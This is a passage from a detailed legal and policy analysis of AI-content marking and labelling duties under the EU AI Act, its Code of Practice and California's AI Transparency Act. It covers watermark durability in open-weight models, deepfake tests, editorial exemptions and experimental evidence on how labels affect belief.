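After mild training, the mark is still good evidence. After stronger training it is much less useful to a social network, which has to check huge numbers of pictures. A threshold of 45 bits would wrongly flag about 780 of every million unmarked pictures, and a threshold of 42 bits about 8,400.

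A mark in the decoder doesn't fade when someone retrains the generator, but it lasts only as long as people keep using that decoder. Rebuffi and colleagues therefore recommend marking the decoder when the generator changes often, and marking the generator when an unmarked decoder is already public.

Other results look better. *LoRA-Key* (2026) puts the watermark in a small add-on to the model. The extractor still read about 90% and 93% of the bits correctly on two popular models that other people had fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion 1.4, even when the test included attacks on the mark. It recognised 88% and 93% of the marked pictures. However, this was a different test, because the mark was in the add-on and not in the weights that the fine-tuning had changed. The method is also meant to protect copyright, so it suits creators who want their work marked. *AngelFingerprint* (2026) merges a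 similar add-on into the weights of Stable Diffusion 3 before release, which is closer to what a transparency duty would need.

Text watermarks have been harder to preserve. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) tested the existing methods against three common changes to a model: fine-tuning, merging (combining the weights of several models into one) and quantization (storing the weights less precisely to save memory). It concluded that the methods were not durable. Providers sometimes make such changes themselves. Black Forest Labs, for example, publishes a quantized version of FLUX 3 Image Klein that cuts the generator's size from 11.2 GB to 5.6 GB.

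In July 2026, *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* introduced the first text watermark designed specifically to survive merging. The researchers tested it with three merging methods, several fine-tuned models and repeated rounds of merging. The watermark fills one of the gaps Gloaguen and colleagues found, but a developer needs one that survives all three kinds of change to a model, often one after another.

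### What the law asks of open releases

The AI Act exempts AI systems under free and open-source licences from many of its rules, but not from Article 50. A company that gives away a finished image app with all its source code has to mark the app's pictures like any other system provider. Under point 24 of the European Commission's Guidelines, however, an open-source component that isn't itself an AI system, such as a model, dataset or tool, is outside Article 50.

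Models with open weights aren't always open source. The AI Act describes a free and open-source licence as one that lets people freely use, modify and redistribute the software. FLUX.2 [dev], a larger model than the klein series, has a non-commercial licence, and the European Open Source AI Index found no published training code for it. Article 50 duties depend on whether the release is a system, so the licence makes almost no difference to them.

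The licence matters under the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. For free and open-source releases, Measure 1.2 lets signatories recommend in the documentation that users leave metadata marks in place, instead of prohibiting their deliberate removal. An open-source licence is supposed to let people modify the software, and a prohibition would restrict how they can do so. The exception applies only to the prohibition, so a signatory that releases an open-source *system* still has to mark its output and provide a means of detecting it.

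The Code normally requires signatories to keep secret the private key that signs metadata, but it waives this requirement where secure handling isn't possible. For example, an app that signs pictures on the user's own computer may have to carry the key with it. A signature from such an app is weaker evidence, since someone who extracts the key could use it to sign a genuine photograph as AI-generated.

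### Weights that come with a ready-to-run script

A developer therefore needs to know whether a release is a model or a system. Under Recital 97 of the AI Act, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system, so a file of weights alone clearly isn't one. But Black Forest Labs also publishes code for running FLUX 3 Image Klein, including a demo with a graphical interface, and the Commission's Guidelines don't say whether weights and code together make a system.

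Point 11 of the Guidelines gives a possible test for who counts as a provider. It describes a provider as a company whose customers can use its application directly, "without the need for modifications or additional components".

| What the developer publishes | Is it a system? |
|---|---|
| Weights alone | No |
| Weights and sample code for programmers | Unclear |
| Weights and a demo with a graphical interface | Probably |
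| An installable app that contains the weights | Yes |
| A demo that runs on the developer's website | Yes |

The second row is the hardest. A programmer can type a description into a script and get a picture, so the package already functions as an image generator. The developer can reply that the script only shows other programmers how to build something. In its model card, for example, Black Forest Labs encourages developers to use the FLUX.2 code as "a starting point". Point 24 supports this reply because it exempts tools for "customisation and integration into an AI system". But it excludes components that are an AI system "in part or in whole", so a developer can't rely on the exemption for a whole package if one part is a working app.

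Whether a model packaged with a script is a component or a system probably depends on whom the script is for, though a court might draw the line differently. The package is closer to a component if the instructions assume that the reader can program and intends to build on the model, and closer to a system if they tell an ordinary person how to start making pictures, even without a polished interface.

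If the package is a system, the developer has to mark its output, but it isn't clear that the mark must be built into the weights. How robust the marking must be depends partly on the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which the Commission says doesn't necessarily include experimental research. A developer could point to the results on fine-tuning and argue that built-in marks aren't mature yet, so a watermark switched on by default in the script should be enough. An authority could answer that the Commission's definition of robustness includes deliberate attacks, and that a mark users can leave out is hardly robust. For images, the authority's case is getting stronger, since Rebuffi and colleagues' built-in marks work well as long as nobody retrains the model.

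The distinction also gives developers a reason not to add an easy-to-use demo with a working watermark. A developer that adds one may become responsible for marking and detection. If it publishes only the weights and leaves the demo to volunteers, it has no duty under Article 50, although the public can make the same pictures.

### A private person who runs the model at home

A guest who disliked the hotel in the travel company's advertisement could download FLUX 3 Image Klein from a hosting site, load it into a free interface on her gaming laptop and make a realistic picture of the hotel's pool full of rubbish. She could then post it on a social network as a holiday photo.

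| Party | Why Article 50 doesn't require it to mark or label the picture |
|---|---|
| Black Forest Labs | It supplied her with a model, not a system |
| Hosting site | It only offered another company's weights for download |
| Maker of the interface | It supplied a tool without a model inside |
| Guest | She used the model for purely personal reasons |
| Social network | It only distributes what she made |

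The guest's exemption wouldn't help her if she were a system provider. She probably isn't one, even though she combined the weights and the interface into a working system for her own use, because a provider puts a system into service under its own name or trademark. A person who loads a file into a program at home doesn't normally do that. The Commission's examples of exempt use also include deepfakes that individuals make in a personal capacity and spread on social media.

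The interface maker's position is less certain. If its program downloads the weights automatically and the maker presents it as a complete image generator, the maker probably supplies a system and has to mark the output. The guest's picture would then carry a mark, unless she changed the program.

The guest may have broken other laws, such as those on defamation, and the Digital Services Act requires the social network to process a notice that the picture is illegal. But the hotel must first discover the picture and explain what is wrong with it. In the meantime, viewers get no warning and may decide against booking. The picture also carries no mark that the social network could use to warn them. California has also put a duty on hosting sites, which could cover a party that Article 50 leaves out.

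### Whether developers of open models should owe more

Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) argues that open releases speed up research and let developers, from "kitchen table startups" to large enterprises, build tools that the company would never have thought of. The company also acknowledges that others can run its models without its oversight and that it can't withdraw every copy if it discovers a flaw. This lack of control supports lighter duties, because it seems unfair to punish a developer for unmarked pictures that it can neither see nor stop. EU lawmakers accepted similar reasoning when they exempted open-source components, and EU product liability law also exempts some open-source software.

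Another objection to requiring developers to build watermarks into their models is the extra work. The thesis *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) notes that a developer has to modify every model and recheck its image quality, whereas a single separate encoder can serve them all. Building the watermark into each model also makes it harder for the industry to agree on one standard. A strict duty may also affect competition, because it would be easiest to enforce against Black Forest Labs, which is based in Freiburg. In February 2026, the company described itself as the only European or American lab releasing leading open-weight models for images and video, in competition with China's largest technology firms.

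But the same thesis recommends that developers build in watermarks before they make models public, and the Code's drafters first proposed that signatories mark output at the model level. One argument for both proposals is that release is the last chance to add a mark for every later user. Another is that, in the guest's story, only the developer has the skills and the opportunity to add one.

Black Forest Labs' safety work supports this side. Before release, the company trained its FLUX.2 models several times to stop them from producing child sexual abuse material and sexual images of real people without their consent. It reports that this removed 77–98% of the weaknesses its testers found in earlier versions. The tests couldn't directly measure how well the protections survive deliberate modification, but the company considers the protections worthwhile because they make abuse harder. The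 same reasoning applies to an imperfect watermark, which wouldn't stop a skilled forger but would mark pictures made by people who, like the hotel guest, use the model without modifying it.

Any new duty is limited by the fact that old models remain available. In Black Forest Labs' internal evaluations, FLUX 3 Image Klein leads FLUX.2 klein 9B by 91 Elo points. That corresponds to winning about 63% of direct comparisons, so people would still prefer the older model's picture more than a third of the time. Someone who wants unmarked pictures could keep using the older model for years. A duty on new releases would therefore take effect slowly, as people move to better models.

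For images, a limited duty still seems worthwhile. Companies that commercially publish weights for new image models could be required to build in the best practical watermark and offer a free detector, without being responsible for what others later do to the weights. Hobbyists and academic researchers could stay exempt. For text, the evidence doesn't yet support such a duty, because a watermark that disappears when people fine-tune or compress a model would help readers too little to justify the developer's work.

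## Advertisers and publishers that use AI-generated content

Suppose a perfume brand hires an advertising agency to make a video for a social network, and the agency generates a famous actress with an AI tool instead of filming her. Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires a label that viewers can see. The agency must provide the label if it decided by itself to use AI, but the brand must provide it if the brand directed how the agency used AI.

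### Whether the brand or the agency is the deployer

If a brand asks an agency only for a glamorous film, the agency decides whether and how to use AI, so the agency is the deployer. If the brand instead tells the agency to generate an actress with a particular tool and corrects each version, the brand is probably the deployer, and the agency is more like a freelancer working under the brand's control.

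Many briefs give the agency only partial direction on AI. A brand might tell its agency to use AI where it saves money, but leave the other decisions to the agency. The European Commission's example of a client that isn't a deployer doesn't quite fit, because that client takes no decisions about whether or how the agency uses AI. Yet one sentence in a brief hardly gives the brand authority over the tool. The Commission doesn't say whether the brand and the agency can both be deployers for the same video, and the Act's definition doesn't rule it out.

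An authority could argue that the brand is responsible for the tool's output because it will normally approve the finished film. But if approval were enough, almost every client would be a deployer, and the Commission's example would make little sense. The two companies can avoid this dispute by agreeing in their contract who adds the label. The brand can safely agree to do it, since adding a label doesn't in itself make a company a deployer.

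### The four-part test for a deepfake

An AI-generated or manipulated image, recording or video is a deepfake if it meets four conditions:

1. It clearly resembles its subject, though it need not be identical.
2. The subject exists.
3. The subject is a person, object, place, event or "entity", which the Commission takes to mean an animal or other living thing.
4. It would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful.

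The perfume video meets all four, even if the agency didn't intend to deceive anyone. The actress's permission wouldn't change this, because viewers would still take the video for a recording of her.

The word "existing" is the part of the Act's definition of a deepfake most open to dispute. The Commission considers it enough that the subject "can plausibly exist", so an image of an invented fashion model who looks like nobody in particular can count as a deepfake. This reading leaves the word with almost no effect, although an invented person can mislead viewers as much as a copy of a real one can. A fashion company that replaces its models with synthetic people could reasonably ask a court to reject the Commission's reading.

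Whether content appears authentic depends on who is likely to see it. It may be enough that children or elderly people in the foreseeable audience would be fooled, even if most adults wouldn't. The Commission gives several examples from advertising:

| Advertisement | Deepfake? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated celebrity promoting a product | Yes | Viewers would think the celebrity took part |
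| AI-generated product that looks better than the real one | Yes | It can mislead buyers about the product |
| Real car against an AI-generated background | Usually not | The picture still shows the car accurately |
| Mice arguing about cheese | No | Nobody would believe it |

By the same reasoning, the travel company's hotel picture is a deepfake, because a beach, unlike the road behind a car, is part of what the customer pays for.

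### Art, satire and creative advertisements

If a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, the deployer need only disclose it in a way that doesn't spoil the work. Under the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a cinema could put the notice on the ticket, and a gallery could put it in the exhibition leaflet. The Code also mentions end credits, even though it requires disclosure by the first exposure and credits appear after the audience has seen the film. A film company that relied on end credits alone would therefore be taking a risk.

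Some advertisements may qualify for the lighter rule, but the perfume video probably doesn't. The Commission rejects the lighter rule for a teleshopping-style video with simulated customers and for a synthetic influencer who only demonstrates a sponsored product. The perfume video, in which an actress sprays perfume on her wrist, is similar to both. The agency would have a better case if the video showed her as a ruler of ancient Rome bathing in the perfume. But if a deepfake is both creative and informative, the normal labelling rule applies.

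### When a publisher has to label text

Article 50(4) also covers AI-generated text, but only if the text informs the public on matters of public interest. The perfume's product description therefore needs no label unless it makes claims about matters such as health or sustainability. A listed company's report to investors needs a label, and so does a newspaper's AI summary of a reporter's article about a town council decision, unless the publisher qualifies for the editorial exemption.

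The exemption has two conditions. First, someone with relevant knowledge must review the substance of the text, or an editor must have real control over it. Second, a person or company must hold editorial responsibility for publishing it. The review has to include fact-checking, so correcting the spelling isn't enough. The exemption no longer applies if AI substantially changes the text after the editor has approved it, so a news site that uses AI to rewrite approved articles for different readers could lose it.

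Signatories of the Code that aren't already subject to media standards must have a review policy. It must give the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, and describe the measures and staff that ensure proper review. These signatories must also publish contact details. Media companies can rely on their existing editorial procedures.

Nobody has to document the review of individual articles. This protects journalists from authorities that want to inspect their drafts, but it also makes false claims of review hard to disprove. An authority could still compare the number of articles with the number of editors. An editor who approves 400 articles in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which is too little time to check many facts.

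The exemption can cover a lot of text. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) mentions a German tabloid whose "AI journalist" wrote 11% of its articles. If the tabloid's editors properly check those articles, none of them needs a label. Readers can then hold someone responsible for mistakes, but they don't learn that AI wrote the article. A deepfake photograph beside the text still needs a label, even if an editor has carefully reviewed it.

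### The EU icons and where to put them

The EU offers three free icons. The basic one has the letters "AI", and the other two add the word "generated" or "modified". According to PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline*, the "modified" icon is for existing human-made content altered with AI. The agency would use "generated" for a wholly synthetic video and "modified" if it filmed another woman and replaced her face. In user tests for the Code, people noticed and understood the icons significantly better when they included a word.

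Deployers may use other clear labels instead, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Nabor ikon v slovenskem jeziku za označevanje vsebin, ustvarjenih z UI*. A signatory's own label must still have "AI" as its main element, or the equivalent abbreviation if national language law requires it.

| Content | Where signatories put the label |
|---|---|
| Image | On the image, for example in the top right corner |
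| Video | At the start, after interruptions and, where possible, at regular intervals |
| Audio | In a spoken notice at the start, plus a visual label if there is a screen |
| Text | At the beginning, for example near the headline |

Viewers must be able to notice the label without clicking on anything. The agency would do best to keep the icon on screen throughout a twenty-second advertisement, so that screenshots and short clips also show it.

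While the Code was being drafted, AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, objected that the label mainly warns people and doesn't explain how AI was used. The final Code only encourages signatories to add such details in a second layer that opens when someone taps the icon. This seems a reasonable compromise for small screens, but viewers of the perfume video would learn much more from "the actress did not take part" than from "AI generated".

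### How the AI tool can help

Measure 1.4 of the Code encourages system providers to build in an option that adds a visible label as soon as the tool creates the content. The user decides whether to apply it. This division makes sense because the provider knows that AI made the video but can't tell whether the agency will publish it or only show it at a meeting. If the tool lacks this option, the agency can add the icon with ordinary editing software. The agency therefore depends much less on its supplier than does an app company that needs a text watermark.

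The tool's machine-readable mark helps other companies in the chain. If the agency doesn't mention that it used AI, the brand can check the finished video with a detection tool. A platform could use the mark to restore a label that somebody has cropped out, if the mark survives the upload.

### What very large platforms have to do

The social network isn't a deployer if it only distributes the perfume video. It would be a deployer if it used AI for its own marketing, and it could be a system provider if it offered its users a video generator.

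The Digital Services Act separately requires very large platforms to identify and reduce systemic risks, such as risks to elections. Its Article 35(1)(k) lists prominent markings on deceptive images, audio and video as one possible measure. The provision covers fakes made with any software, so it is broader than Article 50(4), which covers only AI. But it is weaker because a platform may choose other ways to reduce the risk, and it gives viewers no general right to a label on each fake advertisement.

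A platform can also let users label their own posts. If the label is clear enough, the deployer can rely on it to comply with Article 50(4) on that platform. The label may disappear when somebody copies a video to another site, so an icon inside the video is safer.

### A fan who posts a similar video

A fan of the actress could make a similar video at home and post it without a label, because the AI Act exempts personal use. The exemption is practical, since authorities couldn't realistically supervise every private account and many users have never heard of the Act. But the fan's video may mislead viewers just as much as the agency's, and a post for a million strangers arguably doesn't meet the Act's requirement that the use be "purely personal".

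If the perfume brand then finds the fan's video and reposts it as an advertisement, probably nobody owes a label under Article 50(4). The brand had no authority over the fan's use of AI, so it probably isn't a deployer, and the fan made the video for personal reasons. The law on misleading advertising might still apply. The brand would have a much weaker defence if it had asked the fan to generate the video.

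### What labels do to belief and sharing

Experiments show that labels make people more sceptical of AI-generated content, but often only slightly. Most of these experiments used news or social media posts, so their results may not fully apply to advertisements.

In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans posts with misleading AI-generated images. On average, labels lowered belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in another. A drop of 0.25 would move a typical viewer from the 50th percentile of belief to about the 40th. In the first experiment, a plain "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, about half as much as a "manipulated" label (0.27). The plain label had no clear effect on whether people said they would share the post. The EU's icons resemble this plain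 label, so they may do little to stop a deepfake from spreading.

A deepfake video can still influence people who believe the label saying it is fake. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) made deepfakes in which a fictional official confessed to taking a bribe and a fictional vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. Some participants first read a warning that the video was a deepfake.

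| What participants saw | Judged the official guilty because of the video | Judged the influencer guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake without a warning | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Deepfake with a specific warning | 47.1% | 56.0% |
| Video with the confession obscured | 10.4% | Not tested |

Among people who were warned and accepted that the video was fake, about half still relied on it. The groups were small, and participants may have treated a fake video in a made-up story as a clue to the plot. But Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, found a similar pattern in an experiment with people in the UK. In it, 1,004 people watched a fake witness accuse a politician of a hit-and-run, and another 246 saw no video. A warning lowered viewers' ratings of the politician's guilt, but not to the level of the group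 that saw no video. Both teams used full-sentence warnings before the video, which are harder to miss than an icon in the corner. Someone who notices the icon on the perfume video may therefore still think the actress likes the perfume.

### What labels do to trust in honest content

Labels can also reduce trust in accurate content. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports an experiment in which a representative sample of 3,861 British adults were shown a news article about universal basic income. For half of them, the article ended with an AI icon and a sentence saying that ChatGPT had generated it. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and made readers less interested in the policy, though no less likely to support it. The effect on perceived accuracy was smaller among people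 who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, so it may shrink as the public gets used to the technology.

*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust, whether or not people already suspected it. An advertiser that discloses its use of AI may therefore lose some trust that a competitor keeps by hiding it. Article 50(4) gives the duty to the party that can label most easily, though that party may also have the strongest reason to avoid labelling.

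Labels may affect unlabelled content too. Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 people in the EU and the United States. Half the posts had AI-generated images and half had human-made ones, with equal numbers of true and false claims in each half. One group saw no labels, one saw correct labels on all the AI images, and one saw some wrong labels. The table compares both groups that saw labels with the group that didn't.

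| Post | Effect of labels |
|---|---|
| False claim with an AI image | Fewer people believed it |
| True claim with an AI image | Fewer people believed it |
| False claim with a human-made image | More people believed it |
| True claim with a human-made image | No clear change |

For false claims with AI images, people judged 84.9% correctly when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. That is about one mistake fewer for every 36 posts. To measure how well people distinguished true claims from false ones overall, the researchers calculated

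$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $H$ is the share of true claims a person believed, $F$ is the share of false claims they believed, and $z$ converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. For someone equally inclined to answer "true" or "false", this is a fall from about 59% correct answers to 58%. The drop is tiny, but it suggests that people used the label as a shortcut instead of thinking harder about the claim. The mix of posts was also artificial. Labels would do more good on a platform where most realistic AI images accompany false claims.

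The evidence on unlabelled content is mixed. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that an earlier experiment with AI labels on headlines found no such spillover. But *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites research on credibility warnings in which unlabelled items gained credibility even after researchers explained the labelling policy.

If AI labels have the same effect, Article 50(4)'s exemptions do more harm as more companies comply, because viewers used to seeing labels on advertisements would find the fan's unlabelled video more trustworthy. The provider's marking duty could reduce this problem, since it has no exemption for private use. A platform that detected the mark could label the fan's video and the agency's in the same way, without having to find out who made them or why.

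## California's rules for licensees, hosting sites and platforms

From 1 January 2027, the California AI Transparency Act will require large social networks to check videos like the perfume advertisement for a mark and let viewers see the information it contains. The Act also covers companies that make image, video and audio generators, businesses that license those generators, websites that offer them for download and, from 2028, makers of cameras and phones.

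The state legislature passed the Act in 2024 as SB 942 and extended it in 2025 through AB 853. It began to apply on 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. On 30 September 2026, SB 1000 rewrote much of the California Act with immediate effect.

### Who has to mark content

California puts the marking duty on the "covered provider", meaning anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in the state. The duty originally applied only to systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users, but SB 1000 removed this threshold.

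The Act defines a generative AI system as an AI that can generate synthetic content resembling its training data. This definition covers both a model on its own and a finished app, whereas Article 50 separates models from systems. A lab that only rents out an image model through a public API is therefore probably a covered provider. The app company that rents the model may be one too, but the Act doesn't specify how much a company must add to someone else's model before it "produces" a new system.

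A covered provider must put a mark, called a "latent disclosure", in images, video and audio that its system creates or alters. The mark must convey the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. Article 50 requires much less detail. But California's mark doesn't have to name the base model, so a company that fine-tunes another company's image generator can name only itself and its own product.

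The mark must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", to the extent technically feasible. Ordinary metadata is easy to remove, for example by taking a screenshot. The Act lets the mark link to a permanent web page with the required facts, so a provider could use a watermark that carries only an identifier and put the details on the page.

Providers must offer a free detection tool that accepts files and web links and that other software can query. A small firm can instead send its users to another company's tool, as long as that tool reads the firm's marks and users can easily find it through the firm's app.

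The Act doesn't require marks on text, so the image app's writing tool and Wayfarer, the travel-writing assistant, have no marking duty in California, and neither firm needs a text watermark from its supplier. The legislature left out text even though it is the medium in which app companies depend most on the model provider. This makes the Act easier to comply with, but it doesn't help people who read AI-written newsletters.

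### Why California dropped the visible label

Until 30 September, providers also had to offer users the option of a visible label, which the Act called a "manifest disclosure". SB 1000 deleted this duty. Its sponsor, Senator Josh Becker, argued that visible labels imply that unlabelled content is authentic, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026). The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy objected that visible labels are the most accessible way for people to find out where content came from.

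Becker's concern has some experimental support. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labels on AI images made people more likely to believe false claims paired with human-made images. But the old duty only gave users a choice, and removing it doesn't address the other problem, that an advertiser can publish a realistic AI picture without telling viewers. The Act has no equivalent of the EU duty on deployers to label deepfakes.

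Some people who can't speak because of conditions such as ALS use AI voices, and they may not want even an invisible mark on the audio. Disability Rights California warned that marking it could misrepresent their own words as synthetic and reveal their disability. Until 2029, SB 1000 exempts systems designed mainly as assistive technology. After that, their marks must identify the systems as assistive. A provider that falsely claims the exemption risks a penalty of $50,000 a day.

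### When a licensee removes the mark

SB 942 originally made providers require licensees, by contract, to keep the system's ability to mark content. If a provider learned that a licensee had removed this ability, it had 96 hours to revoke the licence, and the licensee then had to stop using the system. SB 1000 replaced this procedure.

| Step | 2 August to 29 September 2026 | Since 30 September 2026 |
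|---|---|---|
| When granting the licence | Provider requires the licensee to keep the marking | Provider tells the licensee what the Act requires of it |
| When the provider learns that the marking is gone | Provider revokes the licence within 96 hours | Provider terminates the licence or sends a notice within 72 hours |
| What the licensee must do | Stop using the system after revocation | Fix the system or stop within 96 hours of a notice, and report back |
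| If the licensee does nothing | State or local lawyers can seek a court order | Provider reports the licensee to the Attorney General |

Suppose a lab discovers at noon on a Monday that a licensee has switched off the watermark in its image generator to save computing time. The lab has until noon on Thursday to end the licence or send a notice. If it sends the notice at the last moment, the licensee has until noon on the following Monday to restore the watermark or stop using the generator, so the whole process can take seven days. The old rule would have required the lab to revoke the licence by Friday, even if the licensee had removed the watermark by accident and could have restored it in an hour.

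SB 1000 explicitly frees labs from monitoring or investigating their licensees. A lab with thousands of customers could hardly inspect every product they build. The lab's duty begins only when it knows that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies. Because the duty depends on what the lab knows, a lab that tests its customers' apps takes on more work than one that doesn't.

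The industry group TechNet complained in June that the bill left model developers with "the burden of policing downstream compliance". This overstated the burden, since the draft already said that developers didn't have to monitor anyone. TechNet also asked for an exemption for sales to businesses, which the legislature didn't grant.

WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with people who film abuses, defended a strict termination rule. In its experience, provenance information usually disappears after generation, when a licensee strips it or an intermediary reprocesses the file. The final law makes termination optional, but its alternative may be stronger because a licensee that gets a notice has a duty under the Act itself to fix or abandon the system, including any copies and modified versions.

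That duty applies only to licensees that receive a notice. If a lab runs the model on its own servers, this limit hardly matters, because the lab can end the licence by cutting off access. If the licensee has its own copy of the weights, ending the licence doesn't stop the model from working, and the lab might have to go to court. The lab would then do better to send a notice, whether or not it also ends the licence.

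### An app with 50,000 users

An image app with 50,000 monthly users was far too small to be a covered provider in August 2026. It had to keep a large lab's marking only if its contract with that lab required it. Since 30 September, the app company has probably been a covered provider itself. If so, it must ensure that its output carries a mark and that users have a detection tool, even if the lab never checks.

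The app resizes each picture before delivering it. The Act counts resizing, cropping and changes of file format as "minor modifications", which don't create a new duty to mark. But WITNESS points out that a Content Credential is cryptographically tied to the exact bytes of a file, so even a small crop means the credential no longer matches. Software can fix this by issuing a new credential that links to the old one. WITNESS asked the legislature to require this, but the final law doesn't.

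The omission probably makes little difference for the image app, because the app's own system created the picture and the finished file needs a mark. It matters more for a tool that only crops or resizes pictures from elsewhere, because such a tool can break a credential without having to replace it. WITNESS reviewed credentials on major platforms and found that breaking them without replacing them was among the most common causes of lost provenance.

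### A fine-tuned image generator

Suppose a licensee fine-tunes an image model on hotel photographs and the training weakens the watermark built into the weights, as happened in Rebuffi and colleagues' tests. SB 1000's notice procedure depends on whether the modified system still complies, regardless of whether the licensee meant to weaken the watermark.

If the lab finds out and sends a notice, 96 hours should be enough for a company that runs the model on its own servers, because it can sign each picture and add a separate watermark after generation. A company that had already given the tuned weights to customers would have more difficulty. It would need to restore the mark in the weights or persuade every customer to add one.

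The fine-tuner is probably also a covered provider if the public can use its model. California has no compute test like the European Commission's one-third threshold for model providers, so a few hours of training could be enough to make a company a provider. This closes a gap in Article 50, which places no marking duty on a company that only rents out a lightly tuned model. A fine-tuner with only a few private customers might still avoid California's provider duties, because its model may not be "publicly accessible".

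### Weights under an irrevocable licence

The original licence rule was awkward for open-source developers, who normally grant permanent permission to use their work. In the summer of 2026, GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs asked the legislature to change it. GitHub explained that developers can build on each other's code because nobody can later withdraw permission. The coalition suggested following the EU's Code of Practice, under which a developer can simply recommend good practice in its documentation.

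Kühn (2026), in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, rejected this argument on behalf of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software. Kühn argued that:

- none of the widely used generative AI systems is free software anyway
- permissive licences such as the MIT licence allow a distributor to add terms
- the GPL, which requires people to share modified versions under the same licence, already ends when someone breaks its terms, and forbids distribution by anyone who can't satisfy both the licence and the law

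The first point fits commercial chatbots better than image models. FLUX.2 klein 4B, for example, has an Apache 2.0 licence, although many people would want its training data and code before calling it free software. The second point is legally sound, but a developer that adds a termination clause to the MIT licence no longer gives users the permanent permission they expect. The GPL argument is the best of the three because it shows that an "irrevocable" licence can still have conditions.

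SB 1000 avoids most of the dispute by letting the developer send a notice instead of ending the licence. An open-source licence gives permission to use copyrighted work, but it doesn't excuse anyone from obeying other laws. The licensee can therefore have a duty to stop even though the developer hasn't revoked the licence.

The procedure still misses most people who download weights. Black Forest Labs, for example, couldn't identify the hotel guest who made a fake picture of a dirty pool.

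The developer's own marking duty is harder to apply. Black Forest Labs arguably "produces" a publicly accessible system when it publishes weights, so California's law may cover it where Article 50 doesn't. But no mark is extraordinarily difficult to remove when users can change the model that makes it. The Act would have very little effect on open-weight models if "technically feasible" excused the developer completely, and publishing image models would be practically illegal if it excused nothing. A sensible middle reading would require the most durable mark that works in practice, which for images could be one built into the weights.

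### Hosting sites from January 2027

A hosting site must not knowingly offer a generative AI system that doesn't place the required marks. AB 853, which appears with the original Act in the California Business and Professions Code's *AI Transparency Act* (2024), defines a hosting site as any website or app that lets Californians download a system's source code or weights, free or for payment. The definition has no minimum size, so it could include a university's download page as well as Hugging Face.

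SB 1000 made this rule apply much more broadly without changing the rule itself. When only systems with more than a million users had to mark content, a hosting site could concentrate on a small number of well-known developers. Now it must also consider image models that hobbyists upload.

A hosting site's liability depends on what it knows. A site hosting FLUX.2 klein 4B, for example, can see from the documentation that marking is optional, but the Act doesn't specify whether optional marking is enough for the system to "place" disclosures. On a strict reading, the site would have to remove many open image models, because weights without a built-in watermark don't place a mark themselves.

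A hosting site could, at little cost, ask each uploader whether a model marks its output and test the most popular models by generating a few pictures. But it can't add a durable mark to somebody else's weights, and testing every upload would be expensive. A cautious site might block Californian users or remove every image model whose developer doesn't answer. People who want a model that doesn't mark its output could then download it from a foreign site, while hobbyists with harmless models would lose their audience.

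### Large platforms from January 2027

The platform duties apply to social networks, file-sharing services, search engines and mass-messaging services that had more than two million unique monthly users during the previous year. AB 2713, which the governor signed on the same day as SB 1000, rewrote these duties before they took effect. GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) gives the final text.

A large platform must check content for provenance data, which includes where a file came from and how it has been changed. Its interface must reliably indicate whether that data identifies the content as AI-generated, substantially altered by AI or captured by a camera. Users must be able to see the name of the AI system or device and inspect the details. The platform also must not knowingly strip provenance data or digital signatures, to the extent technically feasible. AB 2713 extended this ban to files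 downloaded from the platform.

In the hotel example, the social network would have to show viewers that the beach picture came from an image generator, if the mark survived the app's resizing. Article 50 places no such duty on platforms. California's duty applies regardless of who posted the content, but it doesn't require a platform to guess whether an unmarked picture is artificial.

A platform can also ignore provenance data that isn't compatible with a widely adopted standard, so it doesn't have to build a separate reader for every company's private watermark. This rule also gives model providers a good reason to use Content Credentials, since other marks may never reach viewers.

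The word "knowingly" could cause disputes here too. Many platforms compress uploads automatically, and a platform might argue that it never decided to remove the credential from a particular picture. That argument seems weak if its engineers know that the software removes credentials from every picture. A better argument would be that keeping them wasn't technically feasible, but this would be difficult to show if a competitor already keeps them.

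### How often platforms show the marks

Before these duties, platforms mostly relied on voluntary promises. The *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video to social networks to test which ones fully supported Content Credentials. Its report, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, called the standard "effectively useless" if social networks don't implement it.

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, made 516 posts on five major platforms over three weeks in 2025 and found that all five repeatedly failed to label AI content. It repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools.

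| Platform | AI content labelled in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

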